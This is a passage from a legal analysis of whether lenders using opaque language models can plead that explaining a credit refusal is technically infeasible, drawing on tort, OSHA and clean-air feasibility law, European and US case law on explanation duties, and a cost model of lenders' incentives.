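A lender might argue that it can't be expected to rerun files because other lenders don't either. American law has rejected this kind of argument since the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *The T.J. Hooper* in 1932. In March 1928, the tugs Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast warnings, but the only radios on the tugs belonged to the crews and didn't work. Just one coastal line supplied its tugs with receivers.

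Judge Learned Hand held the tug owner liable. He accepted that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what is required. A good receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the crews had no other way to learn of some dangers. Some operators had already adopted receivers, and he thought this was enough for a court to find that they were right and the others too slack.

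Under the ordinary rule for towing contracts, those suing the tug owner had to prove fault, and they had unusually good evidence. Four other tows had gone into shelter that day, guided by the morning forecast. The Montrose's master testified that he would have sheltered too if he had received the evening forecast. The barges leaked, and their owner failed to meet its burden of proving that it had taken proper care of them.

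Reruns resemble the radio because they are cheap and fairly reliable, and the applicant may have no other way to learn that a missed payment led to her refusal. A court that followed Hand could require them even if most lenders had never tried them, and the case against those lenders would be stronger if even one competitor reran contested files. Attribution graphs compare badly with the radio because they take hours of a specialist's time and often give no satisfying account. Hand was applying a standard of reasonable prudence, which takes cost into account. The phrase "technically feasible" doesn't refer to cost, so a lender has even less reason to rely on what its competitors do.

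### What an industry could be made to develop

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires limits on toxic substances that protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". The cotton industry challenged a limit on cotton dust, which causes brown lung, a disease that had disabled at least 35,000 workers. Compliance would cost an estimated $656.5 million, and the industry wanted the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to weigh this cost against the benefits. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA didn't have to, because "feasible" means "capable of being done". Congress had already put workers' health above every other consideration, except those that made protecting it unachievable.

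That definition does not specify who must be capable, or by when. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had addressed both points a year earlier in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), when it largely upheld OSHA's limit of 50 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of workplace air. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), in the *Harvard Law Review*, quotes the court's test. Technology counts if it is already in use, or if it "has been conceived and is reasonably capable of experimental refinement" and distribution before the deadline. OSHA may therefore require a level of protection that no firm has yet achieved.

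Courts treat economic feasibility separately. A limit can be lawful even if it ruins a few marginal firms, but not if it threatens an industry's existence or competitive structure. OSHA generally presumes that a limit is affordable if it costs less than 1% of revenue and less than 10% of profits.

OSHA must support its feasibility findings with substantial evidence, but courts don't require certainty about the future. After the lead ruling, OSHA reexamined its evidence, and its *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1981) revised the findings for certain industries, six years after the original proposal.

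This burden of proof makes OSHA less ambitious than the legal test allows. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* explains that the agency learns what is possible mainly from site visits and industry surveys, so it struggles to require more than common methods can achieve. For hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer, OSHA proposed a limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre but settled on 5 because it found that too many operations could not reach the lower limit through measures such as ventilation. It estimated that 45 years of exposure at the 5-microgram limit would still cause 10 to 45 extra deaths per 1,000 workers. Respirators would have helped, and OSHA already required them for some jobs, but it excluded them when it worked out the lowest feasible limit.

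A regulator that had to prove an explanation feasible would similarly depend on lenders and developers for its evidence, and they would have little reason to try methods that might then become compulsory. The regulator could also exclude a method that works, as OSHA did with respirators. For example, it might decide that reruns don't count as explanations because they show what changes the output without examining the inside of the model.

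Congress instead put the burden of proof on carmakers. The Clean Air Act required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes in its *Decision of the Administrator on Remand* (1973). This was technology-forcing regulation, in which lawmakers set a target before industry knows how to meet it. Carmakers could ask for a one-year suspension, but they had to show that effective control technology was not available. The statute, quoted in *International Harvester Company v. Ruckelshaus*, also made suspension depend on what a National Academy of Sciences study and other information indicated about available technology. The EPA refused the carmakers' applications.

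In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the refusal back to the EPA. The court found that the carmakers had shown that the technology was more likely than not unavailable, and that the EPA had failed to rebut this. Two months later the EPA granted the extra year but set interim limits that still pushed carmakers towards catalytic converters.

The carmakers won their case on feasibility, but the technology arrived soon afterwards. Placing the burden of proof on them also helped the regulator, because a company that has to prove something can't be done must produce its own test results. A lender with the same burden would have to show what happened when it tried to explain why its model refused applications, and it would have little evidence if it had never tried.

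A legislature can also leave feasibility out, as Quebec's did in its duty to give reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court (1976) held that economic or technological infeasibility was not a ground for challenging the EPA's approval of Missouri's clean-air plan.

### From a research paper to a courtroom

When a new method starts to count legally depends on which of these standards applies. If the standard is scientific knowledge, a published paper can be enough. A market test requires a tool that others can use. A "generally acknowledged" method usually needs some official or professional recognition, and a standard based on custom requires that companies use the method.

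LIME appeared in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, both with free software. In May 2020, three to four years later, Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute described both methods, along with counterfactuals, in their guidance on explaining AI decisions. An international specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, did not come out until 2025. It describes approaches to explanation and which needs they suit. A lender could cite it to show that a method is recognized, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum level of faithfulness.

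The European standards under the AI Act will have more legal force. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Developers of credit-scoring systems generally assess their own compliance, so most would probably treat the standard as what the law requires in practice.

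The European Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. In March 2026, Hummel and colleagues still described them as forthcoming. The standards are to cover Articles 9 to 15 and 17, so they should specify what developers must give deployers, but they won't determine what a bank must tell an applicant under Article 86.

A standard can also limit the duty it is meant to clarify. If developers could comply with it by supplying SHAP values, they would have less reason to adopt a better method. The German Constitutional Court warned of this kind of problem when it said that rigid safety rules could impede technical progress.

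Attribution graphs will probably take much longer to become standard than they took to become usable. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 and helped release free software for it about two months later. If an international specification came as long after the method as one did after SHAP, it would appear in 2033. By then lenders will probably be using very different models.

Expert witnesses can bring a method into court before any standard mentions it. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), US federal judges have considered several factors when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, including whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it is wrong, and whether the relevant experts generally accept it. Reruns do well on most of these points, because the other side's expert can repeat them and ordinary statistics give the margin of error. Nobody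 has established how often an attribution graph would be wrong about a loan decision. A judge might therefore admit the reruns and exclude the graph, even if both experts were equally qualified.

Counterfactual explanations reached the courts largely without going through technical standards committees first. The EU's Court of Justice suggested something similar in its 2025 ruling, eight years after Wachter and her colleagues proposed them. Judges may have been able to use the idea directly because the proposal was written with data protection law in mind and requires no special knowledge of the model.

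### Which date counts

Suppose a developer designs a language model in 2024 and sells it to a lender in June 2025. The lender refuses the applicant in December 2026, and she requests an explanation in June 2027. Attribution graphs didn't exist when the developer designed the model, but they were available for some models when it was sold. A method published in spring 2027 would count only if feasibility depends on the date of her request.

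Under the 1985 product directive, the test was whether the defect could have been discovered when the product went into circulation. The European Parliament and Council have extended that period, so a company must now prove that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if, for example, it can supply software updates. A developer that rents out its model over the internet keeps that control, so it has to follow new research after the model reaches the market.

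The word "or" lets a company argue that it may choose the earlier date. The recital counts against that argument because it mentions only the period of control. However, under the directive, a product does not become defective merely because a better one comes onto the market.

OSHA's lead rule depended on what industry could do by a future deadline. A tort court looks back at what was possible at the time of the accident, and can easily make the mistake of judging by later technology. Hand wrote in 1932 that a good receiver "can now be got at small cost", but the barges had sunk in 1928. A court deciding in 2030 whether a lender could have explained a 2026 refusal would have to avoid the same mistake, and interpretability tools are improving much faster than marine radios did.

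In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, Loredan connects the right to an explanation with Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires companies to build data protection into their systems. Companies must do this, taking into account the state of the art and the cost, both when they choose how to process data and when they process them. If this connection holds, a lender has to think about explanations when it chooses a model as well as when it uses one.

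An early date for judging feasibility has an advantage for applicants because a lender that is still choosing a system can choose a scorecard, which it can explain completely. Once someone has requested an explanation, the lender has to explain the model that made the decision. A later date allows for better tools, but the lender can use them only on the model it has already chosen.

For the explanation itself, it makes most sense to judge feasibility at the date of the request, since that is when the lender has to act. But a lender that had deleted the file or let the developer retire the model could then benefit from its own neglect, because even a simple rerun would no longer be feasible. A court could avoid this by using two dates. It would decide which records and model version the lender should have kept based on what was possible when the lender refused the applicant, and which methods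 the lender must apply to them based on what is possible when she asks for an explanation.

### What a lender would owe today

A language model doesn't add up points, so it can't produce a scorecard's reason list in the strict sense. The closest faithful equivalent is a ranking of the facts the lender has tested, by how much each changes the chance of refusal. The following table gives a judgment on whether a lender would have to supply that ranking for one contested refusal in December 2026, assuming the lender can still run the model.

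| Yardstick | Scorecard-style reason list | Counterfactual | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| This lender's own ability | Yes, for the facts it can test | Yes | No, unless it runs an open-weight model and has a specialist |
| Custom among lenders | Probably not; a list the model writes itself might be enough | Probably not | No |
| Reasonable care, as in *The T.J. Hooper* | Probably | Yes | No |
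| Available on the market | Yes, for the facts it can test | Yes | Perhaps, for an open-weight model |
| Most advanced accessible science | Yes, for the facts it can test | Yes | Yes for an open-weight model, as far as the method works; disputed for a closed one |
| What industry could develop by a deadline | Yes, and probably a fuller one later | Yes | Not today |

A counterfactual explanation is the easiest kind to require. Only a feasibility standard based purely on industry custom would be likely to excuse a lender from giving one.

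Even if cost counted, the reruns would be hard to call infeasible. If each run costs five cents and the lender needs 3,000 runs to test 30 facts, each case costs $150. A lender with 2,000 contested refusals a year would pay $300,000, which is below OSHA's thresholds if it has more than $30 million in revenue and $3 million in profits. Staff time to prepare the altered files would add to the cost, but the lender could reuse much of the procedure.

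Custom is a misleading standard for lists of reasons. Lenders in the United States already send applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, so a lender with a language model could have it write a similar letter. That letter would meet the custom in form even if the reasons in it had not produced the refusal.

Making an attribution graph requires the model's parameters, so a lender that rents a closed model can't use one to trace a decision, however much published research it reads. The lender can argue that no accessible knowledge would let anyone trace the decision from outside. The applicant can reply that the developer could trace it, and that the lender could have negotiated for help or rented a different model. The product cases don't resolve this dispute. Under the development-risk defence, a company can't use its own ignorance as an excuse, but the lender's problem is lack of access,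 so a court could reasonably decide either way.

Who bears the burden of proof would probably not change the result for counterfactuals or graphs. A lender could hardly prove that rerunning a file was infeasible, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a graph could explain a full loan file. The burden matters more for the reason list. One expert might say that testing 30 facts captures the main reasons for a refusal, and another that the decisive detail could be among the thousands nobody tested. If neither convinced the court, the side with the burden would lose.

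## How courts and regulators have treated the plea that a decision cannot be explained

Companies rarely tell a court that they cannot explain a decision. They usually argue that the explanation is a trade secret, that a person made the decision, or that they only supplied a score and someone else decided. Judges have therefore said much more about secrecy than about feasibility. When they found a duty to explain, they mostly enforced it regardless of what the company said about its system. A few went further and stopped public bodies from using systems whose results nobody could explain or check. Others accepted a thin explanation for reasons other than technical impossibility.

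### The ten-euro phone contract

In Europe's leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, whom the courts call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and the bureau went to court. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the bureau had infringed the GDPR by not giving CK that information or, at the very least, by not properly explaining why it was unable to. The second part of this finding might leave some room for a company that really can't explain its system, but Dun & Bradstreet had pleaded trade secrecy.

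The bureau had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that indicated very good credit, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused, saying the bureau had already done enough, although the bureau had told her nothing new since losing. She challenged the refusal in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the bureau still had to tell her.

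The expert said CK should get the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the bureau should also provide a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. That list would involve other people's data, so the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice in Luxembourg how much the GDPR requires the bureau to disclose.

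The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that the right exists to let a person give her view of an automated decision and contest it, which she can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The word "actually" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. If the bureau had reached its result by some method other than equal weighting, it had to explain that method and why the result differed from the one equal weighting gave.

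The court also held that a company can't meet the duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, since neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the operations does not relieve the company of its duty to explain them. The court suggested that the Vienna judges might find it enough for the company to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

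The sentence about complexity is the closest the court came to ruling on feasibility, and a lender that uses a language model could try to distinguish it. Nobody in the case had claimed that the score could not be explained, so the judges had no evidence on that point, and the sentence is not in the operative part of the judgment, which contains the formal answers. The lender could add that its problem is the lack of a reliable method for explaining the decision, rather than complexity itself. This argument is probably too fine to succeed, because CK would need to understand the refusal whatever prevented the bureau from explaining it, and the GDPR gives companies no feasibility clause to rely on when someone asks for access.

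The lender could better argue that the explanation has to contain very little. In the English translation of the judgment, the explanation must let the person understand "which" of her data the system used, and a lender can list the data it fed into any model, however opaque. But the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", and German courts have since applied this fuller standard.

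The Court of Justice held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. It also held that the GDPR precludes laws like Austria's, which as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. It left the Vienna judges to decide what CK should receive.

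### What regulators and courts did with the ruling

Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), had written to the credit bureaus' trade body about it. In September it decided a case about an energy supplier that confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later, relying on a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that the customer had received no meaningful information about the logic. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, it also barred KSV1870 from scoring the customer for automated decisions without consent. It imposed the ban because the automated decision had no legal basis, so even a full explanation would not have lifted it.

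The same month, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for giving boilerplate answers to people whose credit card applications its system had rejected. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a case in which a credit bureau denied making automated decisions. Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that calculating a score is an automated decision when others rely substantially on it.

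A Bavarian regional court, LG Bayreuth, turned the hint about counterfactuals into a specific order in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). Every bank the claimant had asked for a loan of about €3,000 had refused her. The court ordered the credit bureau to tell her, for each score it had sent to those banks, which data it had used and what the score would have been without each item. The court thought this would help her more than a formula because it would show her which behaviour to avoid, and it did not see how an outsider could rebuild the system from such answers. It also awarded her €3,000 for the feeling of powerlessness, though it accepted that the banks might have refused her anyway.

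The order partly addresses the problem of overlapping facts. When two similar items trigger the same penalty, leaving out either one changes nothing, so the court told the bureau to group such items and state what the score would be without the whole group. But facts of different kinds can overlap too. Suppose a missed payment alone lowers the score by 55 points, a short credit history alone lowers it by 45, and both together lower it by 60. The bureau would report changes of 15 and 5, and the applicant would not learn that their combined effect was 60 points.

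In November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden decided a seven-year-old dispute. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, had given a woman with no negative entries a score of 85.96%, and a bank had refused her a €5,000 loan. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA must now rank the data by their influence, say how changes in them would have altered the score, and explain why 85.96% meant a "significantly increased to high risk". IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) adds that the bureau does not have to disclose its algorithm, but abstract or general information is not enough. The court granted leave to appeal.

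### Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers had won similar rights from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023, in three cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had shut several drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. It argued that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions did not apply, because its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found no proof that the review was much more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. Ola had to explain, among other things, how it used a score for the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Both companies had invoked trade secrets, but the court held that protecting these could not justify leaving the drivers without a usable explanation. Later that year an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying in two drivers' cases.

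Uber's main defence, that a member of staff made the decision, is hard to combine with a plea that the decision can't be explained. If that person really weighed the evidence, they had reasons and could have written them down. A lender that gives a loan officer the final say has the same difficulty if it claims that nobody knows why an applicant was refused.

### Complexity as an excuse in American credit law

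Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give specific principal reasons, either with the denial or on request. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and to include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the duty is narrower than the European one, but both require the explanation to reflect how the decision was actually made.

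Courts required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit long before anyone used machine learning in credit decisions. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that "credit references are insufficient" was too vague a reason for refusing to finance a car. The lender had picked the phrase from a sample form.

In a circular of May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, said that a lender could not excuse itself by claiming that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". Lenders could not lawfully use a model if they could not give accurate reasons for its decisions. In a footnote, the CFPB added that lenders using methods such as SHAP, which approximate the model, had to be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation. It warned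 that this might not be possible with less interpretable models.

A second circular, in September 2023, concerned lenders that chose the closest reason listed on the sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of the kind of shop she used, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason to give.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal removed an official statement that complexity is no defence, but it left the statute, the regulation and the commentary unchanged. The agency's November 2025 proposals to change Regulation B concerned discrimination and lending programmes, not the duty to give reasons. In 2026 lenders therefore still have no statutory exception for opaque models.

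In practice, the change affects enforcement. Applicants can sue under the Act, with punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case, but someone who receives a plausible list of reasons seldom has grounds to suspect that it is wrong. A federal examiner could ask the lender how it validated the list. With the agency less interested, a state regulator is more likely to ask, or a claimant's lawyer after a case has begun.

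### Systems that authorities may not use

The withdrawn 2022 circular let lenders use any model, provided they could explain it. Some courts have imposed the same condition on governments, usually because people need to be able to defend themselves against the state.

EU law lets authorities compare air passengers' data with "pre-determined criteria" to pick out people for closer checks. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022, case C-817/19), the Court of Justice held that these words exclude self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court. That concern applies just as much to a neural network with fixed parameters, though authorities could argue that such a network is allowed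 because it no longer changes its own criteria. It would also be odd to describe millions of learned weights as criteria that someone determined in advance.

France's Constitutional Council had reached a comparable result in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018. A new law allowed public bodies to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The Council accepted this only if the body controls the system and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in intelligible form, how it applied the system to them. A public body therefore can't rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation. Nor can it rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it can't disclose without revealing a protected secret. Because the body is barred whether it is unable to explain or forbidden to, there is no need to argue about feasibility.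 The rule doesn't apply when an official considers the output together with other evidence.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered a district's use of scores in decisions to dismiss teachers. The scores were supposed to measure how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. A private company calculated them and kept its equations and code secret, even from the district. The teachers' expert testified without contradiction that the scores would remain a "black box" without access to this information, and the district conceded that correcting one teacher's score could change everybody else's. The judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. He wrote that the remedy for a policy of this kind was to overturn it and leave the trade secrets intact. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss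 teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

A court in The Hague reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about SyRI, a system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud. The Dutch government would not disclose the risk model, partly because it feared people would adapt their behaviour to it. The court could not check how the system worked and held that the law behind it violated the right to private life.

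The Houston and Hague judges dealt with secrecy, while the French Council and the Court of Justice mainly considered systems that rewrite their own rules. None of them heard evidence that a fixed model could not be explained. Still, their reasoning seriously threatens a public body that pleads infeasibility, because the plea amounts to admitting that the affected person can't effectively contest the result. A welfare office could persuade a court that explanation is infeasible and, for that reason, lose the right to use its model.

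### Rulings that accepted a thin explanation

People often cite *State v. Loomis* (2016) as the case in which a court tolerated a black box. Eric Loomis received six years in prison in Wisconsin after the judge saw a risk assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the likelihood of reoffending. The vendor would not disclose how the tool weighted its inputs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that using the assessment had not violated due process, but it required future reports to include written warnings about the tool's limits and held that a score could not determine a sentence. The court noted that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers used to calculate his score. The sentencing judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

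The vendor knew its own weights and refused to share them, so feasibility was not the issue in the case. An expert with access could have examined how the weights produced the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that the court itself did not understand the tool. The case differs from Houston mainly in how much depended on the score. An unexplained score does less harm when a judge has independent reasons for a sentence than when a teacher can lose her job over a low one.

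In Germany, claimants have lost mostly because they couldn't show that an automated decision had taken place. The GDPR duty to explain applies in these cases only if the credit bureau's score was decisive in what the bank or landlord did. First-instance courts generally interpreted this requirement broadly, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. The Bayreuth court, for example, presumed that a bank that pays for a score relies on it.

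Several higher courts have been stricter with claimants. OLG Nürnberg (2025) put the burden of proof on the affected person. It did not require the credit bureau to supply the missing information, because the bureau knows no more than she does about how its customers decide. OLG Bamberg agreed in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) and announced that it intended to dismiss an appeal. Bamberg also hears appeals from Bayreuth, but the facts here were much weaker than in the Bayreuth case. The claimant only vaguely suspected that a bad score had prevented a rental contract, and a private landlord may have had a better offer.

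Austria's highest administrative court agrees with the stricter view. In a case about a mail-order company's credit check, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) set aside an order to explain a score because the lower court had not established that any particular decision rested on it, and the mere possibility was not enough. On the same day, the court ruled that the general economic statistics in a scoring formula are not the consumer's personal data, as PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports. The court expressly left open whether the bureau must disclose those statistics as part of the logic.

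Under these rulings, the affected person must show that the score decided her case before she can demand an explanation, but she needs the explanation to find out whether it did. The problem is smaller when she asks the lender, which knows how it used the score, and it disappears if the lender runs the model itself and lets no human intervene.

Complexity did limit the duty to explain in one respect. OLG Bamberg held that the right to information never extends to every processing step and the underlying algorithms. It quoted an Advocate General's opinion from 2023, which said that an algorithm's complexity is enough to rule out an obligation to disclose it. The opinion's reason was that the GDPR requires information the recipient can understand, so it does not excuse a company that doesn't understand its own system. Two years later, the Court of Justice applied the same reasoning when it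 rejected a bare formula as an explanation and required a better one.

### How a judge could test a claim of impossibility

Suppose the lender with the language model tells a court that no method can establish why the model refused the woman wrongly recorded as missing a payment. To decide whether to believe this, the judge would probably start with the burden of proof. The woman must show that the model made or largely determined the decision. The lender should then have to prove its claim, since it has the model, the file and the records, and the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply. The Austrian ruling of 2019 fits this approach, because it faulted the bureau for not even giving adequate reasons for its silence.

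The judge would then need an expert and would have to ask the right question. The list from the Vienna case suits a scoring formula, in which each factor has a value and an interval. A language model has no such values or intervals, so an expert who asked for them would report that they don't exist, and the lender would appear to have proved its case. *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally* (Mostowy, 2020) offers a better starting point. It draws on cross-examination and due process to argue that explanations based on experiments and counterfactuals best serve the right to contest a decision. A judge could let both sides name facts to test, and have the expert rerun the model on the file without each of them.

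The expert can also test the claim that no method works. She takes 50 files that the model reliably approves and adds a single entry to each that makes the model refuse it. Someone who doesn't know which entries she added then uses the disputed method to look for the cause of each refusal. If the method finds the cause in 45 files, its true success rate is probably at least 78%, and the lender's claim looks wrong. If it finds the cause in only ten, the plea is more credible for that method, though another might do better. An added entry may be easier to find than an original one, so a good result doesn't prove that the method would work on the applicant's file.

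Different claims need different checks:

| What the company claims | What the judge could do |
|---|---|
| No method can find the cause | Have an expert test the method on files with known causes |
| Only the developer could find out | Read the contract, and ask the developer what it could have provided and at what price |
| The model or the file no longer exists | Establish who deleted it, when, and whether a complaint was already pending |
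| An explanation would reveal trade secrets | Inspect the material in private and ask whether a competitor could rebuild the system from the explanation |

The Court of Justice prescribed private inspection for claims of secrecy, and it would also help when a company says it cannot explain a decision. EU rules for trade-secret litigation let a court restrict documents and hearings to a small circle, which must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. Inspection lets the judge find out whether the company is unable to explain its system or merely unwilling, although it can't make an opaque model interpretable. In nearly all the cases so far, the company was unwilling.

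The easiest way for a court to check this plea is to compare it with what the company has promised to disclose in future. The Wiesbaden judges noticed that SCHUFA had announced a new score in April 2025, which used twelve criteria instead of more than 250 and had published points for each. According to PPC Land, they saw no plausible reason for SCHUFA to refuse to explain the old score when it had promised full transparency for the new one. The credit bureau in the Bayreuth case had also told the court that it planned to give comparable information in future.

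A judge could look at competitors in the same way, but would need to choose them carefully. A rival's scorecard shows only that lenders can make explainable decisions, not that anyone could explain this lender's model. If a rival rents the same language model and sends refused applicants the results of reruns, that is much stronger evidence that this lender could explain its decisions too.

Companies sometimes give a fuller explanation after a case has begun. This can end the dispute, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2025) refused to treat a dispute as over when the regulator still considered the improved explanation incomplete. A fuller explanation also weakens any earlier claim that no further explanation was possible.

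### No ruling yet on a feasibility qualifier

No court appears to have interpreted a feasibility qualifier on a duty to explain AI decisions. South Korea's Act has applied only since January 2026, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year, so few disputes have had time to reach a judge. Colorado replaced its "technically feasible" clause, which concerned human review, before the clause took effect.

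A Korean court could borrow from the existing rulings the idea that an explanation must describe what the system actually did, or the Bayreuth method of stating the score without each item. But it could not simply adopt the European answer to complexity, because the Korean provision, unlike the GDPR provision in CK's case, has an exception for technical limits.

The closest official guidance concerns another part of the GDPR. When a company obtains someone's data from a third party, it must normally give that person certain information, including the logic of automated decisions, without waiting for a request. Article 14(5)(b) makes an exception if this "proves impossible" or would take disproportionate effort. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines on transparency that there are no degrees of impossibility, that the company must demonstrate what prevents it from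 giving the information, and that it must provide the information immediately once the obstacle disappears. If the last condition applied to explanations, a lender that had successfully pleaded infeasibility would have to go back to the applicant with an explanation when a method became available.

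## Whether the clause rewards opaque models, and how it could be drafted otherwise

Until a court interprets a feasibility qualifier, lenders have to guess what it will cost them to use a model they can't explain, and that guess can affect which model they choose.

### A lender's choice in numbers

Suppose a lender can use either a scorecard or an opaque model that earns $2 million more a year because it better distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones. Explaining the scorecard's refusals costs $0.5 million a year, mostly for staff who answer applicants and handle disputes. If the law always required an explanation, using the opaque model would break the law and cost the lender $5 million a year in fines, damages and lost business. The table compares each option with using a scorecard that the lender does not have to explain.

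| Law | Scorecard, $ million | Opaque model, $ million | Better choice for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to explain | 0 | +2 | Opaque, by 2 |
| Duty with a qualifier that excuses the opaque model | −0.5 | +2 | Opaque, by 2.5 |
| Duty without a qualifier, breach costs $5 million | −0.5 | −3 | Scorecard, by 2.5 |
| Duty without a qualifier, breach costs $20,000 | −0.5 | +1.98 | Opaque, by 2.48 |

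The qualifier leads the lender to choose the opaque model, whereas an unqualified duty would lead it to choose the scorecard. It also makes the opaque model more attractive than it would be with no law at all, because only a lender that uses the scorecard has to pay for explanations. A lender could prefer an opaque model that earned $0.4 million less than the scorecard, since it would save $0.5 million by not having to provide explanations.

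More generally, a lender that cares only about money will choose the opaque model if

G + C > P × L

Here G is how much more the opaque model earns than the scorecard, C is the cost of explaining the scorecard, L is the cost of a breach, and P is the chance of paying it. A qualifier that excuses the opaque model sets L to zero. Without the qualifier, the example gives 2.5 on the left and 5P on the right, so the duty deters the lender only if P is above one half. Applicants rarely discover that a convincing explanation is false, so P could be much lower. If P is 10%, a breach would have to cost more than $25 million to change the lender's choice.

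The last row uses roughly the maximum fine under South Korea's Act, 30 million won. A lender would have to pay 125 such fines a year for the scorecard to be the better choice. Deleting "technically feasible" from the Korean Act would therefore do little on its own to discourage opaque models, unless lawsuits or bad publicity cost lenders far more than the fines.

The second row assumes that the qualifier excuses the lender completely, which is unlikely if courts read it sensibly. Rerunning the files of 2,000 applicants who contest their refusals might cost $300,000 a year, and almost any feasibility standard would require it. The opaque model's advantage would then fall from $2.5 million to $2.2 million. The lender would still choose it, but mainly for its accuracy, and the applicants would learn something useful. If the standard also considered other models the lender could have chosen,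 the lender could not plead infeasibility at all, and the result would be the same as in the third row.

### Publishing a method, or withholding a model

A feasibility qualifier can also discourage research. Suppose a bank builds its own models and discovers how to trace their refusals faithfully, but doing so for every applicant would cost $1 million a year. If feasibility depends on published science, the bank can avoid that cost by keeping the discovery secret. If it depends on what the bank itself can do, keeping the method secret would not excuse the bank from using it, so the bank is safest if it never looks for one.

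This effect is probably weaker for the companies that do most of the research. The duty to explain falls mainly on deployers, so a laboratory that sells language models to banks can publish a better method without having to explain decisions to applicants. Its customers might pay more for a model they can explain. A bank might also want to publish a method if its rivals would then have to spend more on explanations than it does. But a bank that finds its own method expensive has little reason to disclose it.

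Withholding access to a model is a more practical problem. If only the deployer's ability to explain counts, a developer can make an explanation infeasible by not supplying the necessary records. The lender deploying the model has little reason to object, because better access would give it more to explain. It might also have to pay for that access, for example an extra $50,000 a year for full records.

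Companies already make AI decisions harder to explain without intending to, as Piernot describes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026). They often record the inputs and outputs of an AI service but not which version of the model ran, which instructions and documents it received, or what cut-offs applied. A different supplier may hold each of these details. American bank regulators also accept, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), that vendors might not give banks their code, data or methodology. A law could remove the advantage of withholding access by treating anything the developer can do as feasible for the deployer. A lender that deploys a model would then have a reason to negotiate for the records before signing the contract.

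### How much accuracy an interpretable model loses

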